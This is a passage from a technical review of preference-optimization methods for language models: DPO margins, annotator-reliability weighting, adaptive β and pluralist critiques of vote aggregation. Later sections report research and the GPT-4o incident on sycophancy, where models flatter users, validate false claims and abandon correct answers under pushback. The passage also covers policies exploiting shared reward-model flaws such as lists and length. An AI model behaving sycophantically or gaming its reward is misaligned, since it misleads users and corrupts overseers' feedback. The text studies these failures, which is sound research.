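The weight on a pair is then σ(m − β·g). With margins of 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades, the weights start at 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. Each weight falls to 0.5 when g reaches m/β, which is 20, 40 or 60 at β = 0.05. The strongest grade starts with only 1.3 times the weight of the weakest, so a margin mainly changes how long training keeps widening the gap. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia's researchers also tried multiplying the loss by the strength, which makes the strongest grade count three times as much as the weakest from the start.

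A margin doesn't give training a stopping point, and where votes conflict, it exaggerates the majority's preference. If six annotators prefer A and four prefer B, all with a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at β·g = 0.73, compared with 0.405 without the margin. The policy therefore moves as far as it would without a margin if 68% had preferred A.

Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), by Kim and colleagues (2024), instead turns the stated strength of a preference into a soft label. If the label for grade k is σ(2.2k), the three grades get labels of 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%, and training stops when the gap reaches 2.2k/β. This is close to proportional updating, but it uses one person's stated strength instead of a vote share.

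*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* reran these methods on HelpSteer3, starting from two of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama models. Skywork, a separate reward model, compared each policy's answers to 800 prompts with a DPO policy's answers.

| Method | Win rate against DPO, 1B model | Win rate against DPO, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with margin k | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO, margin 0.75k | 51.4% | 52.8% |
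| MMPO | 49.1% | 45.8% |

The 95% intervals extend about 3.4 points either way. Only the full margin on the 8B model clearly beat DPO, and MMPO clearly lost to DPO on that model. Each policy came from a single training run, so the results are weak evidence for ranking the three methods, but they give little reason to expect stated strength alone to help much.

### Ranking comparisons by agreement

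ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses strength signals only to rank comparisons. It requires the reward difference to be larger where the signal is stronger, but doesn't specify how much larger. It first groups comparisons whose signals are comparable, such as those from one annotator, and ranks them within each group. It then adds an artificial item with a score of zero at the bottom of each ranking.

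For two comparisons with reward differences s₁ and s₂, where the first has the stronger signal, the model gives this ranking the probability

e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the probability is 0.49. If they are swapped, it is 0.22, so training favors the first case. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases. The zero-score item keeps the differences positive, and the method reduces to Bradley–Terry when a group has only one comparison.

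In MultiPref, four annotators judged each pair of responses and said whether their preference was clear or slight. Kaufmann and colleagues combined these judgments into an agreement score. They counted a clear vote as 1 and a slight vote as 0.5, subtracted votes for the other response, and divided the total by four. The score mixes agreement with strength, so four slight votes for A give 0.5, as do three clear votes for A and one clear vote for B.

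They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using one randomly chosen annotator's preference for each pair, and repeated every experiment 30 times. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2.

| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

The gain from stated strength was within the noise. Response time did no better than a random order, perhaps because annotators spent part of that time writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

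As a control, even random rankings beat the baseline on held-out MultiPref pairs, 72.2% to 70.9%, so the ranking loss partly acts as a general guard against overfitting. But on RewardBench 2, random rankings hurt performance while rankings based on agreement improved it, so the agreement scores carried information.

With agreement rankings, the reward model matched the baseline's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so the method used about 2.8 times as many judgments. A fairer comparison is with Bradley–Terry models that also use all four annotations. Soft labels based on the agreement score gained only 0.5 points and soft labels based on the average vote lost 0.4, and neither change was significant. The order of the agreement scores was more useful than their size, perhaps because their scale is arbitrary.

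Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train a language policy with these reward models. They did train policies on simulated control tasks, where the improvements often fell within the margin of error.

### Learning which annotators to trust

A developer who knows who labeled each pair can estimate how reliable each person is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has one correct label and that annotator k gives it with probability η_k. If p is the probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded preference, σ(β·g) in DPO, then the probability that the label is correct is

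w = p·η_k / [p·η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)].

Training uses w as a soft label and recomputes it as the policy changes. The estimate of η_k moves towards the average w of annotator k's labels. The table shows the weights for an annotator with a reliability of 0.9.

| Policy's probability for the recorded preference | Probability that the label is correct | Weight in DPO | Weight in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
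| 95% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

DPO gives the most weight to the labels that most contradict the policy, while RE-PO gives them little weight. RE-PO's net weight is w − p, which is positive whenever η_k is above one half, so training doesn't then reverse direction on a bad label, contrary to what Cao and colleagues say. Because the net weight stays positive, no finite gap minimises the loss on a single label, so RE-PO doesn't limit how far the policy moves on labels it treats as correct.

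RE-PO can catch real labeling mistakes. In one pair, the prompt asked for a single category number. The preferred response gave the right number and then rambled through several unrelated questions, while the rejected response gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

But the reliability estimate comes from the policy, so it isn't independent evidence. A careful annotator with unusual tastes will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model already predicts the correct preferences with perfect calibration, a condition that assumes much of what preference training is supposed to achieve. In an experiment with artificially corrupted labels, the estimates tracked the amount of noise closely, but artificial noise is easier to detect than a shared misconception.

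On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, RE-PO improved on ordinary DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. The gains were similar with a different automatic judge, but they don't show that knowing the annotators helped. On another dataset with no annotator identities, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's work, and Mistral's score rose even more, from 28.5% to 35.5%. It reached only about 31% when the starting reliability was 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9. A run on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all annotators would show what the individual estimates add.

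### Setting β from the policy's own gap

Wu and colleagues began with a dialogue dataset from Anthropic in which the two responses to a prompt were often similar. They made a second version by replacing the rejected responses with ones from a small fine-tuned model, which widened the gap in quality. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the original, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. On the altered version, a larger β helped. The size of the gap may not be the only reason for the different results, because the two versions also differ in the source of the rejected responses.

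Their method adjusts β for each batch:

β = β₀·[1 + α·(M − M₀)],

where M is the batch's average of β₀·g, M₀ is a running average of M, and α sets how strongly β responds. They tried a separate β for each pair but found it could make training unstable. The method also samples mostly pairs whose gaps are close to the running average, to avoid outliers. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% over DPO for Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

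If one response is much better than the other, this rule does the opposite of proportional updating, since it gives the clearest preferences the largest β and the shortest final distance. But M is zero for every pair at the start and grows as the policy learns, so a large M mostly means that the policy has already learned the preference. It doesn't directly measure the quality of the responses.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy would behave if it had trained with a slightly smaller or larger β. It does this by moving the policy's outputs slightly away from the reference model's or towards them. If moving away separates the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly, ε-DPO lowers the pair's β to β/(1 + ε). If moving closer does,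 it raises the pair's β to β/(1 − ε). The average β across the batch then becomes the starting β for the next step.

For whole responses, moving away from the reference changes the policy's log-odds by ε·g, so the test amounts to checking whether g is positive. The actual calculation is done token by token and only approximates this. ε-DPO therefore tends to lower β on a pair the policy has learned well, while β-DPO raises it. Both papers report better results than DPO. That would be surprising if the policy's gap were a good measure of the evidence, because at least one method would be adjusting β in the wrong direction.

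Much of ε-DPO's gain could come from gradually lowering β for all pairs rather than from adjusting it for each pair. If ε is 0.01, two pairs in the same step can differ in β by only about 2%. But the changes accumulate, and 100 steps that each lowered β for every pair would take it from 0.1 to 0.037.

MixDPO, a 2026 method by Imai and colleagues, lets β vary to reflect people's different sensitivities. It averages the predicted preference probability over a learned distribution of β values, so it doesn't single out particular comparisons as more trustworthy. In the HelpSteer3 reruns, its win rate against DPO was 49.4% for the 1B model and 48.1% for the 8B model, so the two methods were about even.

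β-DPO did terribly in those reruns, winning 24.5% for the 1B model and 8.7% for the 8B model, whose answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. On the older HelpSteer2 dataset it won 57.6%. The reruns may have treated it unfairly, because they put g itself into the formula where Wu and colleagues use β₀·g. With β₀ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, a batch whose average gap is 5 below the running average should lower β by 5%. In the reruns it would push β to the minimum allowed, 0.001. Either way, a rule that lets the policy's behavior set its own penalty can go badly wrong.

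### Weak preferences and noisy voters

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins*, published in September 2026, starts from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which some prompts produce noisier judgments than others:

P(A over B) = σ((r_A − r_B)/q),

where q is the amount of noise for that prompt. Votes reveal only the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. A difference of 0.4 with q = 1 and a difference of 4 with q = 10 both make people choose A 60% of the time, and collecting a million more votes wouldn't separate them. Fang and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity with vote shares.

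The value of q affects how far a policy should move. If 60% of people choose A and q is 1, A's reward is 0.405 higher. If q is 2, the difference is 0.81, and the optimal policy moves twice as far. Noisier votes therefore justify moving further on the same split, because the underlying preference must be stronger to produce it. A developer who assumed that an uneven vote meant a weak preference would move the policy less.

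Stated strengths can resolve the ambiguity and reveal the noise, q, if and only if no set of scores for the individual responses reproduces all the margins. Suppose we know, for three responses to one prompt, how far the model's reward difference in each comparison exceeds a known margin, in units of q. If the margins for A over B, B over C and A over C are 1, 1 and 2, they add up as ordinary reward differences would, and q remains unknown. If all three are 1, they don't add up, so adding the excesses for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q, which gives q.

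Real datasets almost never meet this condition. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, none of HelpSteer2's 6,765 prompts meet it, and only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 do. Even for those 12, meeting the condition would not be enough in practice, because the theorem assumes the model's scores are known, while annotators supply only choices and grades.

### Estimating a scale for each prompt

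The paper therefore estimates a relative scale by pooling information across prompts. It splits the prompts into five groups and trains five trial policies with margins, each on four of the groups. Each policy then scores the comparisons in the group left out of its training. A small network predicts a scale q, between 0.5 and 2, from a summary of the prompt. The predicted q tends to be larger where the policies' gaps fall short of the margins that people's grades imply.

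The final policy can use this scale in two ways. If k is the stated strength, the quantity inside σ is either

β·g/q − k or (β·g − k)/q.

The two formulas treat noisy prompts differently. With β = 0.05 and k = 2, the first gives a score of zero at a gap of 20 when q is 0.5 and at a gap of 80 when q is 2, so noisier prompts require more movement. The second gives zero at a gap of 40 for any q, and a larger q only weakens the pull around that point. A third version uses the second formula but divides each response's log-ratio by its length, so that variation in length isn't mistaken for noise.

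These are the win rates against DPO on the same 800 HelpSteer3 prompts. SimPO is an existing method that averages over length but uses neither stated strengths nor a reference model.

| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Scale applied before the margin | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Scale applied after the margin | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Scale after the margin, length-normalized | 61.5% | 65.3% |

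Without length normalization, the learned scale adds little to the 8B model, since margins alone reached 54.8%. With length normalization, the scale seems to matter more. A length-normalized policy with q fixed at 1 won 56.6% against DPO, and the policy with the learned scale won 57.7% against that policy (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with q fixed at 1 and 16.4% for DPO. The five trial policies add considerably to the compute needed for training.

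The scale probably doesn't measure noise in human judgments. The network never receives individual annotators' votes, and a prompt can get a large q just because the trial policies found it difficult. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to predict how widely the annotators' grades varied. Its predictions for new prompts had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation. A 1B policy trained with these nearly useless predictions still beat DPO 54.4% of the time, close to the 55.9% for the main version. The researchers accept that a better policy isn't evidence that the method found the noise.

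The paper's test on held-out annotators, which produced the 3.65-point difference described earlier, evaluates the grades, not the learned scale. When the other annotators agreed on a response but preferred it only weakly, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When their preference was moderate or strong, the held-out annotator agreed in all 3,929 votes. People are rarely that consistent. One possible reason is that the dataset's publishers removed votes that differed too much from the rest, in which case strong grades would guarantee agreement. The test also doesn't show whether strong grades reflect a larger reward difference or less noise, which is the ambiguity the paper was meant to address.

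### Less overoptimization, or only higher scores?

To show that a method reduces overoptimization, an experiment has to track quality as the policy moves away from its reference model. Most of these studies compare only finished policies, so a higher score could mean that the new policy stopped before its quality fell, or that it learned faster in the same number of steps.

For the uncertainty-normalized methods, faster or better-directed learning is the more likely explanation. Each main HelpSteer3 run used 150 batches of 128 comparisons, about half of one pass through the data. The 8B DPO policy beat its starting model 59.4% of the time, and nothing indicates that it had passed its peak. The length-normalized policy beat the same starting model 70.1% of the time, but without KL divergences there is no way to tell whether it moved further from that model or improved more over the same distance.

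ε-DPO comes closest to the right test. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with several values of β and compared performance with KL divergence. Their method made better use of a given divergence than TR-DPO, which periodically resets the reference model. This is evidence for better control of distance. It isn't evidence for weighing people's feedback more accurately, because ε-DPO gets its signal from the two models' outputs.

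ResponseRank's random rankings are the best check that a strength signal carries information, but that experiment tested only the reward model. A more convincing study would train one policy with weights based on agreement and another with the same weights shuffled among the pairs, then have people compare their outputs at equal KL divergences from the reference model.

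## Whether agreement among annotators measures the strength of evidence

Weighting comparisons by agreement assumes that a close vote is weak evidence and a lopsided vote is strong evidence. Either assumption can fail. Annotators may split because they want different things, in which case a close vote accurately measures a divided public. They may also agree because they all make the same mistake.

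### A close vote can justify a large move

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers to a contested question and split 500–500. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the developer knows precisely that people are evenly divided. Suppose also that the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and B 1%. Proportional updating sets the log-ratio gap to zero because the votes favor neither answer, so B stays at 1%. A developer who wanted the model to reflect the public would raise B to 50%, which requires a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the reference model.

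Pluralists hold that people can have stable, opposed values, and that a model serving all of them should accommodate the division instead of treating it as noise. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) adds that combining conflicting preferences is a collective decision, which developers usually make implicitly or not at all. It proposes using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to make that decision openly.

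### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. The public version of HelpSteer2 omits the samples with the most disagreement, so the researchers restored them.

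They then sorted samples of these pairs by hand. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table shows the main ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether a response is safe | 16% | 0% |
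| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the pairs, so most of this disagreement doesn't come from carelessness. Little of it comes from a clash of deep values either. One pair, for example, has a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. A model that chose between these lengths at random would often annoy both kinds of reader. It would do better to work out what the user wants, or to ask.

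Reward models' scores mostly fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which use a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average where annotators agreed and by 1.22 where they diverged. The difference was 1.34 where annotators had strong and opposite preferences. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. This weakens the argument for a single β that the policy automatically moves less where annotators are split, because the policy does so only if the reward model has learned where they are split. A model that predicted a distribution of rewards for each response was better at identifying the divided pairs.

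### One reward for two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, mood or instructions. Their example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Its users, most of whom come from richer families, say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.

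Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 point of value from an answer that mentions the grant. The other 20% gain 10 points, because the grant determines whether they can afford to go. Mentioning the grant therefore gains the average user 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so a reward model scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 lower. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy mentions the grant 20% of the time at β = 1 and about one time in a million at β = 0.1.

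The votes would be the same if the grant were worth 1,000 points to the low-income students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always tell from comparisons alone which response has the higher average value, even with unlimited data. Weighting by agreement therefore can't fix this example, and would treat an 80% majority as fairly strong evidence for leaving the grant out.

They also prove that a single reward fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This ranking can contradict a direct vote between two responses. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the dataset compares every pair equally often. The reward then ranks B above A, because their Borda counts are 70% and 60%, even though 60% of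 people prefer A to B.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, so it gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, which predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B. Whether the update favors A or B depends on what people think of C. Rewarding the highest average also gives annotators a reason to lie. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would get the highest reward.

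A developer can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, then calculated the share of the total variation in value that the response explains. The share was 0.89 for a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and 0.77 for one about harmlessness, but it fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two without recording which instruction each annotator had followed. The variance that the response doesn't explain won't shrink with more data, unlike the uncertainty that pessimistic methods are meant to penalise.

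### Preference collapse

Even a reward that represents the votes perfectly can produce a policy that ignores the minority. The Bayesian formula implies that, at β = 1, the policy matches the votes only if the reference model gives both responses equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, regard the reference model's influence as a bias because that model has not yet been aligned with anyone's preferences. If the reference model almost never gives one of the responses, the trained policy almost never gives that response either, which they call preference collapse.

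The researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and compared the reference model's probabilities for the two. One response usually had nearly all the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible. If one response has 50 more tokens than the other, and each of those has a probability of 0.8, the extra tokens make it about 70,000 times less likely. A 60–40 vote in its favor multiplies its odds by only 1.5 at β = 1.

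This comparison exaggerates the harm, though. There are far more ways to word a long answer than a short one, so each wording can be rare even when long answers as a group are common. The harm to a minority depends on the total probability of all the responses that express its view, which comparing two particular texts doesn't measure.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the KL penalty. They look for a term R that depends only on the policy's own probability for a response, and that makes the best policy give each response a probability proportional to exp(r). Any two responses would then appear in the same ratio as their votes. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the condition

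R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't change the optimum, so training maximises

E[r(x,y) − log π(y|x)].

The second term is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. This is the ordinary objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every string of tokens the same probability.

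Nearly all such strings are nonsense, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. The policy gets its fluency from the reference model, even though that model may be biased. Xiao and colleagues recommend applying the new term only to responses that the reference model gives more than a minimum probability, and the usual KL term to the rest. This reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model.

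Both figures compare the policy with a reward model, so matching the reward model's errors would count as success. Xiao and colleagues also want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. A developer would have to identify those prompts and couldn't do so from a vote share.

### Do soft labels protect the minority?

Soft labels record the minority's votes. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested them on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and averaged those separate outputs at the end. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label.

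| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Predictions matching a minority annotator, contested posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Confidence when wrong about hate versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on any group of contested posts, and all three models matched minority annotators at about the same low rate. The disagreement seemed genuine. Annotators had marked the words that led to their choice, and those who chose different labels marked words that overlapped at least as much as those who chose the same label. They were apparently reading the same insult and judging it differently. With three annotators per post, though, a 2–1 split could still be one person's mistake.

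Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the loss has to be fixed during annotation, not training, but their test can't establish that. A classifier that predicted every vote share exactly would still give the majority's label to every post with a 2–1 split, because it has to choose one label, and it would match the minority 0% of the time. Soft labels can produce changes like the fall in confidence from 71.0% to 64.8%. A language model that always gives its most likely response has the same limitation as the classifier, however well its probabilities match the votes.

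Results are better when a model reports the whole distribution of labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset about irony that records each annotator's gender. A model that predicted this distribution fitted both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels. It didn't narrow the gap between the two groups, because a shared model gives only one distribution per comment and can't represent each group's judgments separately. Most of the improvement came from adjusting an existing model's probabilities without retraining it.

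An assistant can do the equivalent of reporting the distribution by telling the user that people disagree and explaining why. To help one group without harming another, it needs some information about who is asking.

### People who disagree with themselves

The pluralist argument depends on preferences being stable, which a single round of voting can't establish. A 60–40 vote could come from a population in which 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B, or from identical people who each choose A 60% of the time, largely on a whim. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two, because everyone in the first population would repeat their choice, while people in the second would repeat it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

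The 68% repeat rate in the ten-person test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits neither extreme. People repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had called a response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If each person has a favorite and picks it with the same probability on each occasion, a 68% repeat rate means that probability is 80% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Because the sample is so small, the probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 88%.

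When annotators waver this much, a developer should expect people's preferences to be less evenly split than their votes. If everyone picks their favorite 80% of the time, a 60–40 vote means that about 67% of people favor A, since 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.6. Asking annotators the same question again is a direct way to reduce the confusion between a weak preference and a noisy one. Repeat questions cost as much as new votes, which may be why so few datasets include them.

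### Reward models that make the same mistake

Agreement can also mislead, and the simplest case involves automatic judges. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each task by pretraining five copies of a T5 language model from different random starting points, then fine-tuning each copy five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more on responses from a trained policy, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

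This disagreement was useful because agreement among more independent reward models was stronger evidence that a summary was good. When the researchers used an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored the pick above the starting policy's summary 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and it averaged 85.3% for a single reward model.

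But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five flaws that even the separately pretrained models rewarded. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A policy trained to write factually consistent summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

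The annotators' preferences didn't account for the policy's many lists, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Once the policy's responses stopped resembling the training data, the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, and an ensemble penalty can't catch errors that every model shares.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of reward models in an ensemble grows, the policy trained on their average score approaches the policy that their expected score would produce. That is the right policy if the models' errors are independent and average zero, but a biased one if the models share a bias. A smaller β increases the effect of a shared error. If every model overrates a response by 0.5, the policy's odds of giving that response rise by a factor of 1.6 at β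 = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1.

### When people prefer flattery

People share biases too, and the best-studied example involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, annotators were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

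More recent evidence suggests that the bias in preference data is real but usually small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three datasets with a grader that takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The paper also reports another research group's finding that preferred responses were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones across four datasets.

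A small margin among annotators can still have a large effect on the model. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and annotators choose the response that agrees with it 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 65% of the time at β = 0.1 and 23% of the time at β = 1. This example supports proportional updating, because a rule that counts each piece of evidence once limits the effect of a weak bias.

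They can't claim the case where the shared bias is strong. The table shows the results of the earlier proportional rule, with a Beta(10,10) prior and β = 1, for three invented comparisons with 100 votes each. In each comparison, the reference model gives both responses equally often.

| Comparison | Votes | Log-ratio gap | Policy's share of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or casual tone | 50–50 | 0 | 50% |
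| Correct answer beats a subtle error | 60–40 | 0.34 | 58% |
| Flattering error beats a blunt correction | 90–10 | 1.61 | 83% |

The policy moves furthest where the annotators are most wrong. With 1,000 votes in the same proportions, the flattering error's share rises to 89%, so more feedback makes the outcome worse. A fixed penalty on ordinary winner-only labels doesn't prevent the error either, but agreement weighting makes it worse by giving the flattering comparison more influence than the comparison the majority got right.

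### Consistent labels and no visible fault

The bias may not be visible in any single comparison. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user disagree. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

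A fixed rule labeled about half the DPO pairs. It always preferred the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, to the one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, so the labels were perfectly consistent. The large model usually writes better answers, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%.

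Nothing in the pairs looked sycophantic. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn conversations, and the few in which a user corrected a fact showed no improper agreement. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. An annotator reviewing the pairs one at a time could reasonably have approved nearly all of them, so a measure of annotator agreement would have given them high weights.

The other large group of pairs drew on 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing between responses. Training on that group alone caused less than half of the full dataset's increase, but the variety of models probably wasn't the reason. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the main predictor of the increase was how much more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred responses was than the model that wrote the rejected ones. The mixed group fitted the same pattern. Mixing many models makes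 it less likely that an extreme model wrote the responses on one side, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the better models share.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

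The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because of favorable results from trials with users.

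ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so feedback was abundant, and both the ratings and the user trials favored the update. But these weren't independent, because both measured how people felt about a response soon after reading it, and flattery does well on that measure. The judgments of a few testers with a different perspective turned out to be better evidence than a very large number of ratings. OpenAI hasn't said that it weighted feedback by agreement, so the case doesn't test that rule directly, but it does show that large amounts of consistent feedback can be wrong in the same way.

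OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also concedes the pluralist point that a single default personality can't suit everyone who uses the product.

### Counting correlated votes

Supporters of proportional updating have a good reply to much of this. The rule asks for the amount of evidence, and correlated votes contain less of it than independent ones. Suppose each of n votes has variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

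(v/n)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Independent votes would have a variance of v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 100 votes with a correlation of 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9. The table shows other cases.

| Votes | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
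| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a million votes are worth no more than ten independent ones.

This correction makes the proportional rule much more cautious. The 90–10 vote for the flattering error now counts as about 8.3 votes to 0.9. With the same prior, the policy's share of the error falls from 83% to 63%, and it stays at 63% if the developer collects 1,000 votes instead of 100. In the earlier example of a 600–400 vote about a fact, the implied odds fall from more than 10^35 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1 if the 1,000 votes count as ten.

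The right value of ρ depends on whether the developer wants to know which answer people like or which answer is true. If the annotators are a random sample of the public, their votes are independent measurements of what the public likes, even if everyone has the same bias. Correlation then comes from poor sampling, such as hiring all the annotators from one firm and training them with the same guidelines. But if the developer wants to know which answer is true, a shared misconception makes the same votes highly correlated. A developer who used the higher ρ for a question of taste would give too little weight to a genuine majority.

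### What the correction can't fix

Discounting votes makes the policy move less but doesn't change its direction. In the example above, the policy still moves towards the flattering error, from 50% to 63%. The formula describes the random error in an average, so it doesn't account for a bias that pushes every vote the same way.

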